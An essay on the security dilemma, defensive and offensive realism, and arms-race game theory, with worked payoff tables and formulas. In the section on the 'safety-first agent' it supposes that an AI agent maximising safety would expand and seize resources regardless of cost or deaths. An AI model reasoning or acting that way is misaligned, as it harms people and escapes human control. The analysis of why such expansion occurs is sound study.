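# The Security Dilemma and Defensive Realism as Precedents for Expansion in Search of Security

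## Security without a protector: the basic ideas

A security dilemma arises when the means one party uses to become safer make others less safe. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why a government that wants only its country's survival, and not anyone's land or wealth, may still annex its neighbor. It may want the neighbor's mountain passes as a barrier against a stronger rival, or fear that the rival will take them first. Either way, the neighbor loses its independence, and the rival now has a foreign army closer to its border.

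The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the standard account of the dilemma, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that states content with what they hold often try to control land or supplies beyond their borders, because nobody can guarantee them access to supplies in wartime or keep an enemy out of the country next door. The new territory then needs protection too. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that "those gateways are getting further and further away from India."

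### Anarchy and self-help

Theorists trace this behavior to anarchy, by which they mean not chaos but the absence of a higher authority that could protect the parties or enforce their agreements. A shopkeeper can call the police after a robbery, and a firm can sue a supplier who breaks a contract, but a government under invasion can appeal to allies who may not come. Each state therefore has to protect itself, which theorists call self-help.

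Self-help would matter much less if governments could read one another's intentions, since peaceful ones could then leave each other alone. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, give two reasons why they cannot. First, weapons are ambiguous, since even a shield can help someone attack with a sword. Critics of American missile defense similarly argued that a country able to block retaliation could risk striking first. Second, outsiders cannot know what leaders are thinking, especially when governments keep secrets and sometimes lie. Even a correct reading of a government's intentions can become outdated because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors.

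Scholars disagree about how a government should act under this uncertainty. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen, who writes that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible." Charles Glaser, another political scientist, thinks this is bad advice. Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that planning for the worst can lead a state into overly competitive policies that provoke others. Posen's rule addresses the danger of trusting too much but omits the danger of frightening a neighbor who meant no harm.

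Security also depends on relative strength. An army of 100,000 protects a country well against a neighbor with 50,000 soldiers and badly against one with 500,000. If the country doubles its army, its neighbor becomes less secure even though the neighbor's own army hasn't changed. In private life, people can mostly protect themselves without threatening others. Jervis observes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms no one except burglars. States have few ways to protect themselves that don't alarm other states.

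### Hobbes, Butterfield and Herz

The idea that fear can cause war is at least as old as Thucydides, who explained the war between Athens and Sparta by the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. The British scholar Martin Wight called such fear the prime motive in international politics, and in *Gain, Fear and Glory* he described it as "a rational apprehension of contingent evil" rather than a mere emotion. Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides into English, built an argument on this kind of fear.

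Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asks how people would live with no common power over them. They would be roughly equal, he thinks, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Anyone who plants a field must expect others to come and take it. People fight for gain, for reputation and, out of distrust (which Hobbes calls "diffidence"), for safety. He argues that the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, before they become a danger.

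Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds," but they will not last long against the conquerors if they only defend themselves, so they too must expand.

Hobbes limits anticipation to the point where a man sees "no other power great enough to endanger him." That point is very far off when the weakest can kill the strongest, and in his next chapter Hobbes denies that anyone, however strong or wise, can be secure while the condition lasts. His solution is for people to give up their unlimited liberty together, under a power that can punish those who break the agreement. Kings have no such power above them. He describes them as standing in the "posture of gladiators," with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors, but he thinks this tolerable because their subjects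 can work in peace behind the guns.

The further step in Hobbes's argument depends on some people actually seeking conquest. Around 1950, soon after the Second World War and as an atomic arms race was beginning, two writers argued that a similar conflict could arise even if no one sought conquest.

In a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, the English historian Herbert Butterfield (1950) said that people at war see only the enemy's sins, while a historian writing much later often finds two parties, each half in the right, whom a "terrible predicament" had set against each other. He did not assume that either side was innocent, but he thought ordinary greed and stubbornness were enough to produce such a conflict without any special criminal. *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) traces how, in his lecture, fear hides peaceful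 intentions until even governments anxious to avoid a war become convinced that it is coming. In a 1951 book, Butterfield attributed the difficulty to a failure to enter into the other side's "counter-fear." A government knows that it means no harm, finds it hard to believe that anyone could honestly think otherwise, and so mistakes the other side's precautions for hostility.

John Herz, a German exile who taught politics in the United States, coined the term "security dilemma." His account in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) depends less on misunderstanding. Wherever groups live side by side with no common authority over them, each must worry about attack. Each gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. Later writers call this a spiral, in which each side's defensive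 measures confirm the other's fears and prompt further measures.

If Butterfield is right, a government that understood how it looked from abroad could do something about the problem, though he doubted that any government would reach that understanding in the middle of a quarrel. Herz traces the problem to the way groups live together. An essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva finds grounds for hope in this seemingly gloomier view, since people can change a social arrangement more easily than human nature, and Herz himself favored accommodation between rivals. His argument also depends heavily on the word "entirely". He writes that the cycle continues because none of the groups can ever feel "entirely" secure, so a group content to be fairly secure might drop out of it.

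### Fear and greed

Butterfield and Herz were describing what happens between security seekers, parties that want only to keep what they have and would not expand if they were sure of their safety. Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it wants to expand even when it is safe, though such a state may also be frightened. He prefers this word to the usual labels, "aggressive" and "expansionist," because they describe what a state does without making clear why.

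Two states that seek only security have compatible aims. Both would accept an outcome in which each keeps its own territory, and only fear prevents them from settling on it. If two states want the same province, their aims conflict, and even perfect knowledge of each other's intentions would not remove the conflict. Booth and Wheeler make a similar distinction. They write that once a government has concluded that another state is a definite threat, it faces a "strategic challenge" and no longer a security dilemma.

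A state may build up its military out of greed or insecurity, and the buildup can look the same in either case. In the mid-1930s British ministers did not know what the new Nazi government intended. If they confronted German rearmament, they might intensify the nationalism that the Treaty of Versailles had already aroused; if they accepted it, they might let Germany take the lead in an arms race. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that the usual prescription against a greedy state is deterrence, meaning more military strength and a clear show of resolve. Against an insecure state, the same display can worsen the fear that motivates it.

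Real cases also mix the two motives. Glaser notes that a state seeking only security has good reason to expand when it faces a greedy rival, if expansion would leave it better protected. The political scientist Randall Schweller goes further, arguing that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists. That seems too strict, because a state can be right to fear one neighbor and wrong to fear another, and its defenses against the first may still alarm the second.

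### Defensive and offensive realism

Realists are theorists who explain world politics mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power. They agree that states must look after themselves but disagree about how a sensible state would do so.

Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz hold that anarchy usually rewards restraint, because expansion provokes resistance. *Security Seeking under Anarchy* (Taliaferro 2000) explains that, on this view, the international system gives states a reason to expand only under certain conditions, and leaders often expand because they mistakenly believe that aggression is the only way to be secure. Restraint can be the safer policy even for a state that cares only about itself. Glaser, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, gives the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most defenses against each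 other's missiles so that neither had to fear losing its power to retaliate.

Offensive realists hold that anarchy rewards states for gaining as much power as they can without unacceptable losses. The best-known statement of this view is John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. Snyder's *Mearsheimer's World* summarizes the book as arguing that states constantly seek more power to enhance their security and are locked in a struggle without limit. Rosato (2026) is similarly pessimistic in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete.

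### The safety-first agent

Realists usually treat survival as a state's first concern, but every actual government also wants other things, such as prosperity. Jervis observes that governments differ in how much they will give up for a little more security. The more a state values security above everything else, he adds, the more it reacts to even minimal threats. An imaginary party at the extreme would give up anything for more security.

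A safety-first agent maximizes the probability of avoiding a specified bad outcome, B, and gives no weight to anything else. That probability can approach 1 but cannot reach it while any route to B remains possible, so an agent at 0.99 can try for 0.999, and then for 0.9999. Each gain is smaller than the last. An ordinary decision-maker would stop once the gains no longer justified the effort, but a safety-first agent counts effort, or any other drawback, only if it makes B more likely.

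Objectives of this kind have a respectable origin in finance. In 1952 the British economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule for investors called "safety first." The investor names a disaster level d, a result he cannot afford to fall below, and chooses the portfolio with the smallest probability of ending there. He may know only the average return m of each portfolio and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely returns scatter. Roy therefore used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of disaster whatever the exact shape of the distribution:

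P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (m − d)², where m is greater than d.

To make the right-hand side small, the investor picks the portfolio with the largest value of (m − d)/σ.

Suppose two funds have normally distributed annual returns. The first returns 5 percent on average with a standard deviation of 5, and the second returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 20. If disaster means losing more than 10 percent, the first fund loses that much about once in 740 years and the second about once in six, so Roy's investor buys the first. If disaster means any return below 4 percent, the first fund falls short 42 percent of the time and the second 38 percent, so the same rule leads him to buy the second, more volatile fund. Whether putting safety first leads to a cautious choice therefore depends heavily on where the investor sets the threshold for disaster.

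As Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) state Roy's rule in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, the investor minimizes the probability of disaster on condition that expected final wealth stays at or above the disaster level. Later users often dropped this restraint. Chiu and colleagues show that the investor may then borrow heavily to reach the target, because the size of any shortfall no longer matters to him. The economist Paul Samuelson had warned against a related mistake in *Risk and Uncertainty*. Repeating a favorable bet often enough can make the probability of an overall loss as low as the bettor likes, but Samuelson denied that this alone was a good reason to play, since the largest possible loss grows with every round.

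States and safety-first agents are comparable because both may find that one more unit of control, such as a border province or a reserve of fuel, makes them slightly safer. Slenzok's *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* argues that the theory implies endless expansion only if states pursue an implausible ideal of absolute national security. This is a serious objection to the theory as a description of governments. But a safety-first agent would, by construction, hold something very close to that ideal, and people could build an AI agent with such an objective.

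Yet even this agent need not expand forever. Roy's investor can buy a bond without frightening anyone, but a state that seizes a province frightens others and so creates a provoked risk, the danger that a party's own expansion creates by making others resist it. Suppose a state faces a 5 percent chance of conquest by its old rival and a 1 percent chance of conquest by a coalition of its other neighbors. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the total risk is 6 percent. Taking the province cuts the risk from the rival to 4 percent. If the risk from the coalition rises to 3 percent, the total rises to 7, and an agent that cares only about survival should leave the province alone. If the coalition risk rises only to 1.5 percent, the total falls to 5.5, and the agent should take the province, even if doing so is ruinously expensive and kills many other people. An ordinary security seeker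 might well decide against expansion in that case because of the expense and the deaths.

Two questions therefore apply to every case of expansion for safety, whether the party is an empire or a machine: did the search for security have a stopping point, and did expansion make the party safer? A party reaches a stopping point when it could take more but judges that it is safe enough, or that taking more would put it in greater danger, so a halt forced by defeat does not count. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other, since a state may stop early and still have made more enemies than it can handle, or expand for decades and become safer as a result.

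## Two states that want only to be safe: a worked model

Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if every one of them stays at his post. If a rabbit runs past and one hunter chases it, he will get something to eat, but the others will get nothing. All of them prefer the stag, so nobody has a selfish reason to leave. But a hunter who suspects that someone else is about to leave should chase a rabbit too. Jervis used this "stag hunt" as a model of states that would all rather live in peace. Waiting for the stag corresponds to holding back on weapons, and chasing the rabbit corresponds to arming.

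Suppose two states are in this position and each scores the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are only an illustration.

| | The other state holds back | The other state arms |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state arms** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other state arms. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − p) + 0p on average, or 4 − 4p. Arming is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Arming is better when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, which means when p is above 1/3. So a security seeker that wants nothing its neighbor has will arm even if it is 60 percent confident that the neighbor will hold back (p = 0.4).

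Officials sometimes reason this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be "much worse off." If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

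The threshold of 1/3 depends on two differences between the payoffs. Arming needlessly costs a state 1, the gap between 4 and 3. Being caught unarmed costs it 2, the gap between 2 and 0. In general:

threshold = cost of arming needlessly / (cost of arming needlessly + cost of being caught unarmed).

If attacking is easy, a state caught unarmed may lose its independence, so we change the 0 to −4. The loss from being caught unarmed rises to 6 and the threshold falls to 1/7, so a state will now arm even if it is 85 percent sure its neighbor won't. If attacking is hard, an unarmed state has time to recover, and the 0 might become 1.5. The loss then falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 2/3, so the state can hold back even when it thinks its neighbor is more likely than not to arm.

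Jervis thinks the security dilemma depends most on how much a state would suffer if it were caught unarmed, and he illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger by then. So the Austrian minister Metternich claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of the Italian states. British leaders rejected the idea, which they could do without endangering Britain.

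The formula implies that a state can also benefit from making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American defense analysts argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a government that can survive a surprise attack has less reason to act at the first sign of trouble. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones also reduces vulnerability, because a single betrayal then does little harm.

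An ordinary state that arms needlessly loses money and the benefits of cooperation. A safety-first agent gives these losses no weight, so the formula's numerator, and therefore the threshold, is zero. It will arm if there is any chance that the other side will, unless arming makes the bad outcome more likely.

### Offense, defense and four worlds

Jervis uses two variables to explain why the dilemma is mild in some periods and severe in others. One is the offense-defense balance, or whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. Technology and geography mostly determine this balance, which matters in both peacetime and crises.

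In peacetime it affects arms races. Suppose a state can offset every dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with 50 cents of defenses. The rival adds $100 million, the state answers with $50 million, the rival answers that with $25 million, and however long they continue, the total never passes $200 million. If each dollar instead takes $1.50 to offset, the answers run to $150 million, then $225 million, then about $338 million, and the race has no natural end. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning follows Jervis.)

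In a crisis, a government that merely expects a war has a reason to start it if attackers have the advantage. If defenders have the advantage, attacking early wastes soldiers, so it makes more sense to wait. Jervis makes a similar point about frontiers. States with open borders tend either to expand or to be absorbed by their neighbors, but this process stops, or at least slows, when the border reaches a mountain range or some other natural obstacle, because a state behind it can protect itself without taking more territory.

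The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A fort, for example, can stop an army but can't be used to invade another country. If all defensive weapons were like this, peaceful states could recognize each other by what they bought. They would have warning when a neighbor started buying offensive weapons, and they could agree to ban those weapons.

Most weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, joked that it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, France would be unable to come in, and the countries of Central Europe would begin to see their foreign policies differently. Egypt's attack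 on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Jervis admits that nobody can draw a clean line, but he points out that most delegations at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack.

The two variables give four combinations.

| Who has the advantage? | Can outsiders tell offensive forces from defensive ones? | Result for security seekers | Example from Jervis |
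|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | No | Attack looks like the best protection, so peaceful states behave like aggressors | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it |
| Defenders | No | Arms alarm the neighbors, but only somewhat, and all can be fairly safe | Most periods of history, with forts backed by mobile armies |
| Attackers | Yes | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed | An imagined world of missile submarines that enemies can easily hunt down |
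| Defenders | Yes | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone | Missile submarines that enemies cannot find |

A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation, but it can also destroy the other side's missiles before they launch, so each side has to worry about how many the other builds. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were useful mainly for retaliation, because they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use for finding other submarines. A state that wanted to threaten its rival's submarines had to buy different equipment, which a peaceful state could choose not to buy.

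Jervis's second example of the safest world is Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century, as it would have been if decision makers had understood the available technology. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage, and governments that knew this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of toward the enemy's territory. Jervis thus uses the same continent, with much the same weapons, as an example of both the most dangerous world and the safest, depending on what people believed.

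### How fear spreads

So far the model has taken p as given. But a state's estimate of whether its neighbor will arm should depend partly on how frightened the neighbor is, and the neighbor's fear depends on its own estimate of whether the first state will arm.

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten percent of states are greedy and always arm. The other 90 percent are security seekers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 5 to 50 percent. Every state knows these proportions, but none can tell what kind of neighbor it has.

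Because of the greedy states, each state expects its neighbor to arm with a probability of at least 10 percent. That is enough to make the most nervous one-ninth of security seekers arm, since their thresholds are below 10 percent. They make up another 10 percent of all states, so the expected share that arms rises to 20 percent. At 20 percent, a third of the security seekers arm, which raises the share to 40 percent. At 40 percent, seven-ninths of them arm, which raises it to 80 percent. Every security seeker has a threshold below 80 percent, so all states arm. Decision makers can reason through the whole sequence before any state has bought a weapon.

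This result is sensitive to the initial share of greedy states. If only 4 percent of states were greedy, no security seeker would have a threshold low enough to arm in response, and the share of states arming could stay at 4 percent.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a more striking result, in which the greedy can be as rare as one likes. In their model, two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each has its own cost of building, c, which the other does not know. A state without the weapon loses d if the other has it, and a state that alone has the weapon gains a small amount, μ. If a state expects the other to build with probability p, it does better to build when

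c < pd + (1 − p)μ.

Greedy states, those whose cost is below μ, will build regardless of what they expect the other state to do. Now suppose a state with a higher cost c expects every state with a lower cost to build. Let F(c) be the share of states with costs below c. If F(c)d is at least as large as c, this state will build as well. Baliga and Sjöström call this the "multiplier condition" when it holds for every possible cost, and they prove that the game then has only one equilibrium, in which every state builds.

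Suppose that being caught without the weapon costs 100, that being the only one armed gains a state μ = 1, and that building costs are spread evenly from 0 to 80. Only one state in 80 is greedy. But a state with a building cost of 2 faces at least a one-in-80 chance of losing 100, an expected loss of at least 1.25. Building avoids that loss and also brings an average gain of almost 1. The total benefit exceeds 2, so the state builds. This makes an armed rival more likely, so states with a cost of 3 build too, and so on up to 80.

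Unlike in the simpler illustration, there is no gap above the greedy states. For each state, there is another only slightly less eager to arm, so fear can spread from one to the next. The spread stops if eager states are rare enough, because a state with a fairly high cost of arming can then reason that even if every more eager state arms, it will probably not meet one. Whether real governments resemble the first case or the second is an empirical question.

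Talk can also break the chain. Baliga and Sjöström show that when greedy states are very rare, an equilibrium exists in which the two sides exchange messages first and an arms race almost never follows. This is surprising because even an aggressive state wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every state has reason to claim to be peaceful and none has an obvious reason to believe it. In this equilibrium, the most aggressive states and the ordinary peaceful ones both announce that they are doves. The nervous states in between, who mostly want to do whatever the other side does, announce that they are hawks. Two hawks can trust each other, since neither is greedy. When a hawk meets a dove, both arm. When two doves meet, the ordinary peaceful ones hold back, because the nervous states have all announced that they are hawks and the aggressive ones are too rare to worry about.

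Foreign ministries seem unlikely to manage anything so delicate, and the game also has equilibria in which everyone ignores the talk. A concession that would hurt a greedy state is more convincing than any announcement. Baliga and Sjöström add that talking does little good when striking first brings a large advantage. Each player may then prefer to attack even if the other would not, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

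States can also misread what has already happened. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, study a version of the game in which one state moves first and the other may mistake a peaceful move for a hostile one. Suppose that 10 percent of states always act with hostility and that observers misread 5 percent of peaceful acts. Out of 1,000 acts, 100 are hostile and another 45 only look hostile. An observer who sees apparent hostility should be 69 percent sure that it is real, far above the threshold of 1/3. Better information makes false alarms rarer but also more believable. If observers misread only 1 percent of peaceful acts, there are just 9 false alarms, but an observer who sees apparent hostility should be 92 percent sure that it is real.

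Matters get worse when the states meet repeatedly and the misread state does not know that its neighbor misread it. It sees its neighbor turn hostile for no apparent reason. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that one such error can start a long conflict, a permanent one, or a cycle of conflict and peace. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had concluded from a one-shot model that tragic spirals between security seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that, over time, such conflicts can remain fairly likely even as the chance of any single misreading approaches zero.

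### When firmness calms and when it provokes

A government that feels threatened often shows firmness, for example by sending more troops to the border. The other side then thinks it is more likely to face an armed opponent. If the other side is a security seeker with a threshold of 1/3, and its estimate of that probability rises from 20 percent to 50 percent, it switches from holding back to arming.

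Now suppose the other side is greedy but can be deterred. Attacking an unarmed neighbor is worth 3 to it, attacking an armed one is worth −5, and staying at home is worth 0. It attacks if 3(1 − p) − 5p > 0, or p < 3/8, so it attacks when p is 20 percent but stays at home when p is 50 percent. The same troops that provoke a state that wants only to be safe can therefore deter a greedy one.

Jervis built two models of how wars start around this contrast. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, notes for a course on American foreign policy, presents them as theories of opposite mistakes. In the spiral model, a government punishes an opponent and wrongly expects better behavior. The opponent, angry or afraid, behaves worse, and the government decides that it was too lenient the first time. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions and wrongly expects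 them to satisfy the opponent. The opponent concludes that threats work, asks for more, and doesn't believe the government when it finally sets a limit.

People caught in a spiral have difficulty noticing it. During Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. Anyone who reasons this way will take an objection to the treaty as proof of guilt. Jervis uses the exchange as an example of the mistake Butterfield described.

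This way of thinking is worth resisting, but a government can resist it too much. After the First World War, the British believed that skillful conciliation could have prevented it, and many then treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) argues that a correct reading of Hitler would have led the British and French to go to war years sooner, while they still had the military advantage. Jervis is much less sure about 1914. Historians who have had the archives for decades still cannot say whether the British judged German intentions correctly, and the judgment is considerably harder for a foreign minister who has a week to decide.

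According to the MIT notes, firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is testing whether others have noticed. Firmness is more dangerous against a state that believes its claims are just, whether or not they are. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, and when the thing conceded would help it take more, so conceding a mountain pass is riskier than conceding a fishing ground.

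Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, objects that both models leave out states that are both greedy and insecure. Weakness invites such a state to attack, while an offensive buildup adds to its fear. A defensive buildup is usually better, because it makes conquest harder without threatening the opponent's territory. But this option exists only to the extent that defensive forces differ from offensive ones.

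The word "spiral" also covers both Butterfield's misunderstandings and the structural problem that Herz described. Notes for another course at MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fueled by misperception, and treat separately the tragic spirals that arise from competition for security. Their remedy for misperception includes a more honest account of a state's own past conduct. The states in the contagion example above make no mistakes, so this remedy would not help them.

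### Can anyone measure the balance?

Much of this theory rests on the offense-defense balance, and critics object that nobody can measure it. The same tank can lead an attack or stop one. The outcome of a battle also depends on numbers, skill and luck, so Germany's victory in 1940 does not by itself prove that attackers had the advantage. If scholars can identify the balance only from who won, the balance explains very little.

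Jervis was aware of the difficulty. He wrote that the 1973 Arab-Israeli war at first seemed to show that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of the defense. A missile cost $20,000 and a tank half a million, so a defender could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. Closer study cast doubt on that conclusion, and Jervis declined to say whether it was right.

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) defends the theory that war is more likely when conquest is easy, testing it against Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789. His version of the offense-defense balance includes geography, social structure and alliances as well as military technology and doctrine. This is realistic, since a country with reliable allies is harder to conquer. But with so many factors, an analyst who already knows that a war broke out can usually find one that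 made conquest look easy.

A narrower definition avoids some of this trouble. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $10 billion and the attacker would need $30 billion to break through, the ratio is 3 and the defense has a large advantage. They think critics have exaggerated how hard it is to measure this. That seems partly right, since military staffs have to estimate what an attack would require whenever they plan one, before they know who will win. But the ratio applies to a particular attacker, defender and piece of ground, and may change with the size of the armies, so it gives less support to claims that the offense or the defense dominated whole eras.

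In *Correspondence* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998), the political scientists James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard challenged both articles, and Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann replied.

Another possible reply is that scholars who want to explain a decision need to know only what the decision makers believed, which war plans and cabinet papers often record. This works well as history, but it gives less reason to hope that a strong defense will bring restraint by itself, because leaders have been wrong in both directions. In 1914 they overrated the offense and rushed to attack. In September 1939, when most of Germany's army was in Poland, the French and British might have attacked successfully in the west, but they had so much faith in the defense that they never seriously considered it.

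## How much power is enough: the dispute among realists

A government that judged the offense-defense balance perfectly would still have to decide how much power to seek. Defensive and offensive realists start from nearly the same premises but give very different advice on this question.

### An appropriate amount

Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist after the Second World War, thought that a rational statesman always tries to accumulate more power, partly because people have an innate desire to dominate. Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, treats power as a means to security and holds that a state can have too much of it. A weak state may invite an attack that a stronger one would have deterred. A very strong state may frighten others into arming or joining forces against it, which theorists call balancing. Sensible statesmen therefore try to have "an appropriate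 amount" of power.

Snyder reports that Waltz supports this with an argument about alliances. A state that wanted as much power as possible would join the stronger side and share the winnings, which is called bandwagoning. If every state did so, one of them would eventually dominate the world. Waltz holds that states usually join the weaker side instead, because they care more about keeping their position than improving it.

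The historian Paul Schroeder denies that states usually balance against a strong state. During the Napoleonic Wars, for example, many sided with France out of fear or in the hope of gaining territory. But Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, thinks that counting the states on each side is the wrong test. Denmark and Saxony could do little for or against Napoleon, while Austria, Britain and Russia were strong enough that their resistance repeatedly put France in danger. Balancing can therefore restrain a state even when most others take no part in it.

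Waltz does not explain how a government would work out the appropriate amount of power, because he considered this outside his subject. His theory describes the pressures on all states, much as a theory of markets describes the pressures on firms but not what any particular firm should do. But a government that wants to follow his advice needs a number, or at least a way to recognize when it has enough, and Mearsheimer thinks it can't have either.

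### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Mearsheimer's argument has five premises, which Snyder and an essay on the website E-International Relations both set out. Each removes a possible reason for a state to be content with what it has.

1. States live in anarchy, so each has to rely on its own strength.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others. Any of them could become a danger, including one that bought its weapons for defense.
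3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, so friendship cannot replace strength.
4. Survival is a state's most important goal, because a conquered state cannot pursue any other. It will not trade safety for wealth or a quiet life.
5. States are rational. They think about the distant future as well as the present and choose the strategy most likely to keep them alive.

Mearsheimer concludes that a state's best strategy is to be as powerful as possible compared with its potential rivals. In an article that the Carnegie Endowment published in 2005, he reasons that the more powerful a state is, the less likely others are to attack it. A state's ultimate aim, in his view, is to be a hegemon, the only great power in the system.

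Waltz would accept most of the list, although Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, points out that Waltz chose not to assume that states are rational. Waltz relied partly on competition to discipline them, since states that ignore the pressures on them suffer for it and others learn from their example. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues, however, that states can survive with many different policies, so competition need not turn all of them into careful seekers of security.

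The larger disagreement is over whether a government can know when it has enough power. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* summarizes Mearsheimer's two reasons for thinking that it cannot. Nobody can say how much stronger than its neighbors a state must be to be safe today, or predict what those neighbors will be able to do in ten or twenty years. A state that is comfortably ahead of a farming country may fall well behind it once that country industrializes. According to Snyder's account, Mearsheimer thinks that great powers believe the safest course is to "achieve hegemony now," while they can, so that they cannot fall short later.

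Snyder doubts that aggression follows from Mearsheimer's five premises. They explain why states fear one another, but a frightened state has reason to keep expanding only if it values a little more safety very highly. He calls Mearsheimer's states "maximizers" and Waltz's "satisficers," because Waltz's states accept a modest amount of security and then turn to other things. Snyder finds it ironic that two theorists who explain politics by the structure of the system differ most over what states want.

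Snyder's objection would not stop a safety-first agent, which is a maximizer by definition, but the resistance that Waltz expects still might.

Mearsheimer recognizes one limit to expansion, which he calls "the stopping power of water." An army can do much less across a large body of water, because landing on a defended shore is very difficult. He therefore thinks that no state can realistically dominate the whole world, unless it could devastate its rivals with nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation. At best, he argues, a great power can dominate its own region and prevent any other state from dominating another. He regards the United States as the only modern state to have done so. It expanded across North America but did not try to conquer Europe, and intervened there only when another state threatened to.

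Snyder isn't convinced that water is what limits overseas expansion. Mearsheimer attributes Japan's successful invasion of the Asian mainland to the weakness of China and Russia, which suggests that strong opponents stop armies more than the sea does. The United States may also have had no wish to rule Europe. Knowing why a state stopped expanding helps predict what it will do next. Better ships and aircraft might lead it to expand again if water had stopped it, but not if it already had all it wanted.

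### The dispute in one formula

Much of the dispute comes down to how much resistance expansion provokes. The following formula is an invented illustration, which neither Waltz nor Mearsheimer uses:

yearly danger = h/(1 + x) + r·x

Here x is the number of provinces the state has added, h is the danger from outside if it adds none, and r is the provoked risk that each province adds. Expansion divides the outside danger by 1 + x, so each province reduces it by less than the one before, while the provoked risk rises by r each time.

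At any point, a little more expansion reduces the outside danger at a rate of h/(1 + x)² and adds provoked risk at a rate of r. The state is safest where the two are equal:

safest x = √(h/r) − 1, or zero if that is negative.

If the outside danger h is 4 percent a year, the results are as follows.

| Provoked risk per province (r) | Safest amount of expansion (x) | Yearly danger at that point |
|---|---|---|
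| 4% or more | 0 | 4% |
| 1% | 1 | 3% |
| 0.1% | about 5.3 | about 1.2% |
| 0 | no stopping point | falls toward 0 |

When r is 1 percent, taking one province cuts the danger from 4 percent to 3 percent. Taking a second raises it to 3.3 percent, and taking a third raises it back to 4 percent, the same as before the state conquered anything.

Defensive realists think r is usually large, and offensive realists think it is often small. But the search for safety has a stopping point unless r is zero.

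An ordinary government would often stop expanding sooner than the formula implies. With r at 0.1 percent, a state that has taken four provinces faces a danger of 1.2 percent a year, and continuing to 5.3 would reduce this by less than 0.04 of a percentage point. Few governments would think so small a reduction worth the money and the deaths, but a safety-first agent would keep expanding.

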